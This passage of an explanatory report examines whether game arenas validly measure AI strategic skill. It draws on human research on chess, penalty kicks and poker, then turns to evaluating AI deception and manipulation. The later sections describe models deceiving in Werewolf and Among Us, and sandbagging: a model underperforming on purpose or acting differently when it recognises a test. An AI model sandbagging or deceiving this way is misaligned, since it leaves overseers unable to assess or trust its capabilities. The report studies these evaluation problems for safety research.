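| Walmart pilot | No | None | Yes | Buyers nominated suppliers | Not reported |
| Nibble at Industry West | No | The shop's usual 20% discount | Yes | Shoppers chose to haggle | Purchases only |
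| FishBargain | No | Simpler versions of the agent | In test conversations only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Project Deal | Yes | A weaker model | Yes | Colleagues volunteered | Exchange of goods in Run A |

Random assignment is practical in ordinary business. *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* describes an older field experiment with an American clothing retailer whose chatbot made cash offers for people's used clothes. The researchers randomly varied how human the chatbot seemed and measured how many people completed the sale. A retailer could compare models the same way.

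Commercial deployments could supply enough shoppers to compare models. Suppose 3% of shoppers buy after haggling with one model and 4% after haggling with another. By the sample-size formula for comparing success rates, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 5,300 shoppers per model, or about 32,000 for six models. Telling 3% from 3.3% would require about 53,000 per model. Industry West alone had thousands of negotiations a month, and Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *AI negotiation platform Nibble notches up a milestone* reports Nibble's claim to have passed one million in total. The main outcome should be profit per shopper assigned to each model, counting non-buyers as zero and deducting returned goods, because a model could raise sales just by giving larger discounts.

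The researchers would also have to use the arena's interface for every model. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between two people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers, the models got higher prices. A ranking from free conversation might therefore not hold for a system like Walmart's, which kept suppliers to a script.

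None of these companies' published results compares models' arena ranks with their commercial performance. Alibaba is well placed to make that comparison. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Alibaba staff, introduces a benchmark of 3,014 bargaining tasks that scores how well a selling agent tracks what the buyer wants. Alibaba also owns a marketplace where thousands of sellers have tried such an agent. It could run several models on the benchmark and in the marketplace, then check whether higher-scoring models sell more, and at better prices.

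## Whether human game experts are better strategists elsewhere

The belief that a strong game player will make a good strategist comes from experience with people. Psychologists and economists have tested it on chess players, poker professionals, footballers and business students, looking for two effects. Playing a game might improve a person's other abilities, or more able people might simply do better at games. A school that pays for chess lessons needs the first effect, but the second is enough for an employer who uses a game to choose between applicants, or a company that uses an arena to choose between models.

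### What chess lessons do for children

Far transfer is improvement in a task very different from the one practised, such as better mathematics after chess lessons. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports a meta-analysis of experiments on chess instruction. According to *Your move*, it covered 24 studies and about 5,200 young people. Those who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on cognitive and academic tests than those who had not, with effects of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. A gain of 0.34 would lift an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile.

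But only one study in the chess meta-analysis had an active control group, whose members take up some other new activity. That study found an effect of 0.10. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* notes that most pupils are enthusiastic about chess, which may make them keener on school in general, and that another enjoyable activity might do the same. Sala and Gobet found many more comparisons with active control groups for music lessons and for working-memory training, which practises holding and using information over short periods.

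| Training | Effect against children who did nothing new | Effect against children with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group. The children got better at the tasks they practised and at similar ones, but not detectably at anything else. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, also puts far transfer close to zero for music, video games and working memory, and notes that chess still has too few studies with active controls.

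These experiments measured schoolwork and general cognitive skills after a course of lessons. They can't rule out that decades of serious play make an adult a better negotiator, but they give no reason to expect it.

### Who becomes a strong player

Good players tend to be intelligent. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time. Among chess players, a 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and others found that stronger players scored higher on tests of solving new problems, mental speed, short-term memory and acquired knowledge. Sala and Gobet's explanation is that more intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

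Other research on learning supports this. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* describes a study in which near-beginners learned a simple piano piece, and general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how fast they learned. The paper also discusses a theory that general ability matters less once someone has specialised knowledge. If that is right, game results could separate able beginners from weak ones but would be a poor guide to which of two grandmasters is cleverer.

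In *Good gamers, good managers?*, Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2020) had forty business students play Civilization, the strategy game used in CivBench, and take part in assessment exercises. According to the abstract, students who scored high in the game were better at problem-solving and at organising and planning. With forty people, a correlation has to be at least 0.31 to be statistically significant, so small studies that report a link tend to overstate its strength. The exercises are also only a test, and a student who does well in them may not manage people well.

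Career success is a better criterion. Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, followed up students five years after they played a top-management game and found positive relationships between many predictors and measures of career success. In another five-year study, *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games*, they used teammates' ratings of each student's behavior during the game. Students rated as influential, good leaders and valuable to the team later reported higher incomes or larger raises. All the rated qualities were related to the number of promotions.

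These are the only results here that link a game to real careers, and they support the employer's use of games. But in the second study, teammates' ratings of leadership and influence predicted promotion, and a profit figure doesn't capture those qualities. An arena that records only who won would miss them too.

General ability could also explain much of a link between games and careers. In an invented example, game scores and career success correlate at 0.30, and each correlates with general ability at 0.50. The partial correlation, with general ability held fixed, is then

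$$\frac{0.30 - 0.50 \times 0.50}{1 - 0.50^2} \approx 0.07.$$

Applicants' performance in the game would help an employer who knows nothing else about them, but would add almost nothing if the employer already had their exam results. The debate champions' lead over laypeople in persuasion is similarly hard to interpret, since preparation and pay could explain some of it.

### Footballers and poker players with playing cards

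Economists have tested strategic skill more directly by giving experts unfamiliar games to play for money. A penalty kick in football (soccer) resembles matching pennies, because the kicker and goalkeeper each pick a side and a predictable player loses. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players in professional matches were about equally successful with each of their options and that their choices didn't depend on their earlier ones. Equilibrium play requires both, because a kicker should use a side more often if it works better, and a goalkeeper could learn any pattern in the kicker's choices.

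Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, then had professional footballers and college students play two games in a laboratory. One had the same structure as a penalty kick. The other, devised by the game theorist Barry O'Neill, was new to everyone. In O'Neill's game, each player secretly picks one of four cards (a diamond, a heart, a club and a spade in a later version). One player wins if exactly one of them picks the diamond, or if both pick the same one of the other three suits. Otherwise the opponent wins.

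In equilibrium, both players pick the diamond 40% of the time and each other suit 20%. Against an opponent who does this, the first player wins 60% of rounds with a diamond, because the opponent picks another suit 60% of the time. The first player also wins 60% of rounds with a heart, because a heart wins when the opponent picks a diamond (40%) or a heart (20%). Neither choice is better, so neither player can gain by changing.

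Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that professionals played very close to equilibrium in both games, while students didn't. In O'Neill's game, the professionals overall chose the four cards 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time. A skill learned on the pitch seemed to have carried over to an abstract card game.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce this result. They gave O'Neill's game to students, to professional players at the World Series of Poker and to 32 people from three American soccer clubs, nearly all of them professional players. The students and poker players also played Hide and Seek, in which a pursuer and an evader each show a red or black card. In equilibrium, both should play red two-thirds of the time. The students played red 61% of the time and the poker players 56%, so the poker players were further from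 equilibrium. In O'Neill's game, the soccer players' overall choices were further from equilibrium than the students' or the poker players'.

Levitt and colleagues tested whether the experts were trying to exploit opponents they expected to be bad. They had some poker players face a computer and told them that it would punish any departure from equilibrium play. These players still didn't play the equilibrium, but their mistakes only slightly reduced their winnings. They won 49.6% of the payoffs in Hide and Seek and 48.5% in O'Neill's game. Other poker players faced a computer that picked its cards with equal probability, and how well they exploited it depended on the game. In O'Neill's game, they won 57.5% of the payoffs, when the best strategy would have averaged 62.5%. In Hide and Seek, they won only 50.9%, when the best strategy would have averaged 75%.

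Levitt and colleagues think the professionals didn't recognise the task. The researchers asked twelve of the footballers whether the game reminded them of another, and none mentioned penalties. They asked the other twenty about penalties directly, and only five gave a clear yes. Few professionals ever take a penalty in a match, so many of these players may also have had little relevant skill to transfer.

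The experiments differed in other ways. The American players used their own locker rooms, faced teammates and played 75 rounds in each role, compared with 200 rounds in a single role in the earlier study. Levitt and colleagues don't know which differences mattered, if any.

The original result may also be less impressive than it looks. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, re-examined the data and, as he later summarised it, found that the footballers' choices were too close to the equilibrium percentages. A player who picks diamonds at random with a 40% chance will miss that figure by chance. Over 200 rounds, the standard deviation is

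$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

so about a third of players should miss by more than that. If far fewer do, they are probably keeping their totals in balance, which isn't the same as being unpredictable.

### A card game that looks like poker

If experts fail because they don't recognise the situation, a familiar setting should help. Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, tested this with a small poker game, using 34 students who played poker online and 42 with no poker experience. In the game, one player puts in 1 chip and the other 2, and each gets a card from a deck of one ace and three kings. The first player either folds or bets 3 more chips. If the first bets, the second either folds or calls with 2 more. After a call, an ace wins the pot of 8, and two kings split it.

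The first player should always bet with an ace and sometimes bluff with a king. Suppose the second player always calls with an ace and calls with a king with probability $c$. When the first player has a king, the second has the ace one time in three, and the bluff then loses 3 chips. Otherwise the bluff gains 3 chips if the second player folds and 1 if they split the pot. The average gain from bluffing, compared with folding, is

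$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-3) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,[3(1-c) + c] = 1 - \tfrac{4}{3}c.$$

This is zero at $c = \tfrac{3}{4}$. If the second player called less often, the first player would gain by always bluffing, and if more often, by never bluffing. Similar reasoning gives the first player a bluffing rate of one-half.

The poker players and the novices both bet too often, but the poker players were closer to equilibrium. They also called at about the right rate, while the novices called too much. Experience therefore carried over to a game that closely resembled poker, though individual poker players still departed from equilibrium more than chance would explain. But in the second half of a match of up to 200 hands, Van Essen and Wooders could no longer detect a difference between the groups' rates of betting and calling.

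Habits carried over along with skill. Van Essen and Wooders had records of some players' online games, and those who bet aggressively online also did so in the experiment. (People had chosen for themselves whether to take up poker, so the study can't separate what poker taught them from what they were like before.)

### Chess players and a growing pile of money

Chess players have to work backwards from a position they want to reach. In backward induction, a form of this reasoning studied by economists, a player starts from the last move of a game and works out the best choice at each earlier one. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass, and the money grows with each pass. The first player can stop at once and take \$4, leaving \$1 for the other. If the first player passes, the second can stop and take \$8, leaving \$2. After six passes, the game ends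 with \$256 for the first player and \$64 for the second.

At the sixth turn, the second player gets \$128 by stopping and \$64 by passing, so they should stop. Knowing this, the first player should stop at the fifth turn, and the same argument applies all the way back to the start. A player who cares only about money and expects the other to reason the same way should therefore take the \$4.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players, including every grandmaster, stopped the centipede game at once. But when Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, ran the game at two American tournaments, the first player stopped at once in 3.9% of 102 games, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so.

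The game is a poor test of skill because the best move depends on the other player. In the American games, first players who passed on the opening move earned \$44.85 on average, about eleven times what they would have earned by stopping. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that games between students and chess players ended at the first move about ten times as often as games between students.

Levitt and colleagues had the same players race to 100 to measure backward induction separately. Players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57.3% of pairs, a player brought the total to 10 and made no mistake afterwards. The researchers then allowed numbers from 1 to 10, which keeps the logic the same but changes the winning totals from multiples of 10 to 1,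 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 12.6% of pairs solved this version at the first opportunity.

Chess rank made little difference to how well people did in the race games. Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either version, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. They could clearly reason backwards, so something else must explain why they didn't stop.

The reason for the gap between 69% and 3.9% is unclear. Playing several games with the same partner is an unlikely cause, because players didn't know more games would follow, and even those who began with the centipede game stopped immediately only 1.9% of the time. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing to a draw in advance or splitting prize money. One grandmaster told them he would have stopped against an enemy but trusted this opponent as a friend.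 The players in the two studies may have been similarly skilled but expected different things of each other.

### From people to models

The human evidence gives some support for using games to identify able people, but little for the idea that playing games makes people better strategists. Whether arenas can identify able models depends on whether abilities are correlated in models as they are in people.

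Skill at games might carry over to other tasks in general-purpose models, because the same network plays cards and writes an offer to a supplier, so better reasoning should help with both. GENSTRAT's results fit this, since models that did well in its card games also did well in unfamiliar games. Like the link between chess skill and intelligence, this indicates that strong performers are strong at several things, but it doesn't show that practice at one improves the others.

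But the link between game skill and wider strategic ability in humans depends partly on how people learn. A person can give a game only a few thousand hours, so those who learn quickly get further. A developer can give a model far more practice than that, so a model's high rank may reflect the amount of training rather than quick learning. KataGo beats Go professionals but can do nothing except play Go. Language models are much less specialised, but a developer could raise one's rank by training it heavily on an arena's games, without improving how it negotiates with people.

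Abilities may also be related differently in models than in people. In Allen and McDonald's business simulation, under its original instructions, the latest models tended to run a company worse than earlier models, despite doing better on exams. An employer would be surprised to find the same pattern among human applicants.

Employers also take for granted many abilities that no game tests. The agent in Stockholm ordered eggs for a café without a stove, and a grandmaster hired to do purchasing would know not to do that. A person's game score is informative partly because almost every adult has this kind of common sense, but a model with the same score may lack it.

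The failure of far transfer in children is also weak evidence about models, because a course of lessons changes a child's brain in a different way, and to a different degree, than training changes a network. A model might learn something general from games, such as checking a plan before acting on it, or it might learn only the games.

Developers could test this more cleanly than psychologists can. They could take two copies of one model, train one on strategy games and the other on unrelated problems with the same amount of computing, and have both negotiate with people. The second copy would be the active control, and the two would be equally able before training because they start out identical. If the game-trained copy got better deals, practice at games would have caused the improvement. Buyers would still need a validation study to choose between existing models, which differ in many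 ways besides how much they have played games.

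## Claims about dangerous deception and manipulation

A firm that picks a slightly worse negotiator because of a misleading leaderboard loses some money. A developer that wrongly concludes that a model can't manipulate people may release it without safeguards, and one that wrongly concludes the opposite may hold back a useful product. Both conclusions are threshold claims, but they need different evidence.

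Games mostly test one kind of manipulation, deception, which Akbulut and colleagues define as deliberately causing false beliefs. A game can easily reward a player for hiding a card, a role or a plan.

### Showing that a capability is present

Suppose a model often wins a game that rewards lying. This shows that it could dangerously deceive people only if:

- it won by deceiving the other players, rather than by playing the rest of the game well
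- the same lies would work on people
- it could use the same means outside the game
- its success with people would reach the stated level of danger

Earlier examples show how these conditions can fail. Cicero won at Diplomacy, but when it played against copies of itself, the content of its messages made no detectable difference. The fake administrator's command that worked on Mistral-Small probably wouldn't work on a person. An arena rating can't meet the last condition by itself, because it only compares models with each other.

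Games also permit lying. In Werewolf, a player who draws the werewolf role has to mislead the others, and they all know that somebody will. A model that lies well in this role is following the rules, so its lies are little evidence that it would lie to a customer. Its results may also overstate or understate how well it could deceive people outside the game. Players who expect lies are harder to fool than someone who trusts an assistant, but they may have to accuse somebody on thin evidence, which people outside a game can decline to do.

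Players also have limited means of deception. They can't forge an invoice, pose as someone's colleague or spend months gaining a target's trust, and their targets can't ask a friend for advice or look anything up. A high score therefore reflects success with a few typed messages inside the game.

A developer can show that a capability exists without a rating, though. One well-documented case would be enough if the model invented a story, kept it consistent under questioning and achieved its goal because a person believed it. Showing that the model can do this reliably would take many cases.

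### Why absence is harder to show

A single case cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because a low score may also result from weak prompting, refusal, deliberate underperformance or a test in the wrong setting.

Prompting alone can greatly change a result. For example, a more aggressive prompt tripled Devstral-Small's wins at Diplomacy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for handling severe risks, calls for tests with the model's most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It treats even that result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better way to draw out the capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the developer put into assessing the risk.

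Safety training can also make a model refuse to manipulate anyone, or do it less well than it could. OpenAI's rules therefore call for testing a version that almost never refuses. An arena score for the released version reflects both ability and safeguards, so it may be a fair guide to what ordinary users will encounter, but not to what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

Akbulut and colleagues may have run into this problem. Gemini 3 Pro was least effective on health, where participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than on finance or policy. The researchers suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its instructions. They also note that the information cards they compared it with were unusually persuasive on health. Either explanation would make Gemini look less capable than it is.

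A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and proposes either testing in a way that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, thezvi writes that this model is much more aware of being evaluated, but that the evidence on how far this affects its results is mixed. A model can easily recognise a round of Werewolf as a game, so one inclined to act differently in tests would have little trouble doing so there.

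Finally, a model may fail in the tested setting and succeed in another. OpenAI's o3, for example, failed against a scripted bot but succeeded with people. Testing on people reduces this problem but does not remove it. Akbulut and colleagues found that results on any one of their three topics did not strongly predict results on the others. They also tested only one-to-one text conversations, not voice, video, companionship or a person using the model to write propaganda.

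Tests can also miss rare successes. If a model fails to manipulate anyone in 300 conversations, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. In a million similar conversations, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 successes.

### What a score does to the probability of danger

In a hypothetical example of how much an imperfect test can establish, a safety team believes that 20% of models like the one it is testing could manipulate people dangerously. In one arena, 70% of the dangerous models and 40% of the others score high.

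Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous, and 14 of those score high. Of the 80 others, 32 score high. A high score therefore puts a model in a group of 46, of which 14, or 30%, are dangerous. A low score puts it in a group of 54, of which 6, or 11%, are dangerous. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If $D$ means that the model is dangerous and $H$ that it scores high, then

$$P(D \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(H \mid D)\,P(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.30.$$

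So a high-scoring model is still probably harmless, and about one in nine low-scoring models is dangerous. The test could improve by catching more of the dangerous models or by flagging fewer harmless ones.

| Test | Dangerous models scoring high | Others scoring high | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
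| Catches more dangerous models | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Raises fewer false alarms | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |

Reducing false alarms mainly makes a high score more convincing. An arena with lifelike human opponents might do this, because tricks that work only on language models would stop earning points. Better prompts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse would help catch more dangerous models, which mainly makes a low score more reassuring.

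Running more games helps only if they would miss a dangerous model for different reasons. Five low scores on independent tests like the original would cut the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to below 1%. But if the model scored low because it refuses to lie, it would probably refuse in all five games, and the chance would stay close to the 11% estimated after one low score.

The final estimate also depends on the starting estimate. After the same high score on the original test, a team that started at 5% would end at 8%, and a team that started at 50% would end at 64%. A single arena score is therefore unlikely to settle their disagreement.

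All these rates are invented, and the real ones can't be calculated from arena results alone. Estimating them would again require a validation study, using models whose ability to manipulate people was already known from experiments. If few of those models were dangerous, the estimate of the arena's detection rate would still be very uncertain.

### Werewolf and Among Us

Kelly proposed Werewolf as a secure setting for two kinds of safety research. A model playing a villager has to detect manipulation by others, and a model playing a werewolf has to deceive them, which lets researchers probe its ability to deceive without real-world consequences.

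The leaderboard Kelly published gave each model a single rating. If such a rating weights the roles equally, a model that wins 70% of its games as a villager and 40% as a werewolf could tie with a model that does the reverse, although a safety team would worry more about the second. Kelly gives an example of what the two leading Gemini models do well: they spot players whose votes contradict their public claims, then use this to build agreement among teammates. This is mainly evidence of skill at detecting deception. Publishing separate results for each role would be an easy improvement.

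Skill at detecting lies in Werewolf may not carry over to monitoring real conversations either. Villagers know that some players are lying and roughly what about, whereas someone checking a customer-service agent's messages doesn't know whether the agent is lying or about what.

In Among Us, a similar game, most players are crewmates who complete tasks around a map, and a few are impostors who try to eliminate them without getting caught. Players act privately, then meet to share suspicions and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analysed 1,100 games of a text version played by language models. The models deceived mostly by equivocating, such as by giving evasive answers, rather than by lying outright, and their deception rarely improved their chances of winning. Ranking these models by wins would therefore be a poor measure of how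 well they deceive, and counting outright lies would miss most of their deception.

Other games may reward deception more. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites O'Gara's 2023 study of the game Hoodwinked, in which stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly by arguing more persuasively rather than acting differently. Those models are now old, but the contrast is a reason not to treat all deception games as one test. *Lies We Can See* also introduces a three-dimensional version of Among Us in which agents can deceive through their words and, unlike in most text games, through their actions.

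Researchers can also score deception directly. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game with one informed agent and several uninformed ones to measure models' propensity to deceive, and has judges rate the transcripts for deception, initiative and scepticism. Direct scoring doesn't depend on who wins, but its accuracy depends on the judges.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used Among Us to look for signs of deception inside the model. According to *Lies We Can See*, they used linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) and sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into separate features. Games suit this work because the software records every player's role, so researchers can tell which claims of innocence are false, which they often couldn't do in a real negotiation. A detector may learn to recognise the impostor's role instead of lying, so it also needs testing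 on lies told outside the game.

Akbulut and colleagues are more sceptical about using games and other simulations to measure manipulation. They argue that such simulations often fail to capture the open-ended, high-stakes situations where harm occurs, and that a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. This objection applies to claims about whether a model can manipulate people. It is a weaker objection to using a game to find out whether a model will attempt deception at all, or to build a lie detector for testing elsewhere.

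### What developers and regulators rely on

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a potentially dangerous capability but removed it from its framework in April 2025. The framework now tracks a capability only if researchers can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It relies instead on rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided experts and that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion.

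Evidence since then has weakened part of the case for removal. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show that researchers can measure persuasion well, and that AI can change opinions more than elite human debaters do in the same text chat. The strongest remaining argument for removal is about severity, because the average effect on opinions fell to about two points after ten months, which is hard to connect with thousands of deaths. That argument is also disputable, because a small lasting shift across an entire electorate could matter a great deal without producing a sudden disaster.

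OpenAI's requirement to test a version of the model that almost never refuses covers only the tracked categories, so it stopped applying to persuasion when OpenAI removed persuasion from them. Some related abilities remain in the framework as subjects for research. One category covers long tasks that a model carries out without human direction, including tricking people into helping with a cyberattack. Another covers undermining safeguards, including by deception.

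The rules may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the September 2025 wording, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google told Axios that its new tests for this risk included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory in March 2026.

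Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published that April, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk. Developers run "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. If the assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can therefore lead directly to its release, so it needs stronger evidence than a claim that the model has one.

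Human experiments are a sound basis for that decision, but Google's framework allows lighter tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that later versions of a model remain below a threshold. Such a test needs to miss very few dangerous models, and there is no way to tell whether a benchmark meets that requirement unless it has been compared with results from people.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower levels that trigger earlier, proportionate precautions for some risks, but not for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes these lower levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. The framework allows for outside experts "as needed" without saying when that would be or what information they would get. The review notes that Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports on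 its models and to seeking external review of them under certain conditions. Outside reviewers could examine a claim that a model lacks a capability by asking, for example, whether the test version could refuse and how hard the testers tried.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm to people. Akbulut and colleagues write that the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A model's success at deceiving other models can't establish harm to people.

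Human experiments can't fully establish whether a model can cause significant harm either, because researchers can't ethically cause such harm to find out. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements, along with small bonuses, as stand-ins. Any claim about serious harm made before a model's release therefore extrapolates from minor decisions to major ones. But results from a person risking a small bonus require less extrapolation than results from a language model losing a game.

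A developer can report that it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, instead of labelling it "dangerous" or "safe". According to thezvi, Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon says that Google can't rule out that the model has reached some of its thresholds. Reporting uncertainty is appropriate when the test is weak, provided the developer then takes precautions instead of treating the uncertainty as a pass.

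### Games as a first screen

The best defence of deception games is that they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. A developer can run thousands of matches overnight, change one instruction at a time, and rerun the same game after each round of training. A sudden rise in successful deception would be a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knew how well the score predicted a model's ability to deceive people. Games also let researchers tell a model to be as ruthless as it can, which would be hard to justify with human participants.

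OpenAI's framework allows a deception game to serve as a "scalable evaluation", an automated test of a proxy for a dangerous capability, with warning levels set in advance. Slower "deep dives", such as expert testing or outside studies, can then check the results. But if no warning level is crossed, OpenAI's safety group may conclude that the model is below the threshold without a deep dive, so the game's results would sometimes receive no further check.

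In the invented example, screening 100 models with the original test would send 46 to experiments with people and clear 54, including 6 dangerous ones. The developer could lower the score at which a model is flagged, so that the test flags 95% of dangerous models and 70% of the others. It would then miss only 1 dangerous model but send 75 models to experiments with people. At 400 conversations per experiment, skipping the other 25 would save 10,000 conversations, which is worthwhile but much less than the low cost of the games might suggest.

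Developers could also estimate how many dangerous models a screen misses by testing some of the low-scoring models on people. If 6 of the 54 models that the original test cleared were dangerous, and the human experiments reliably identified them, testing 20 of the 54 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
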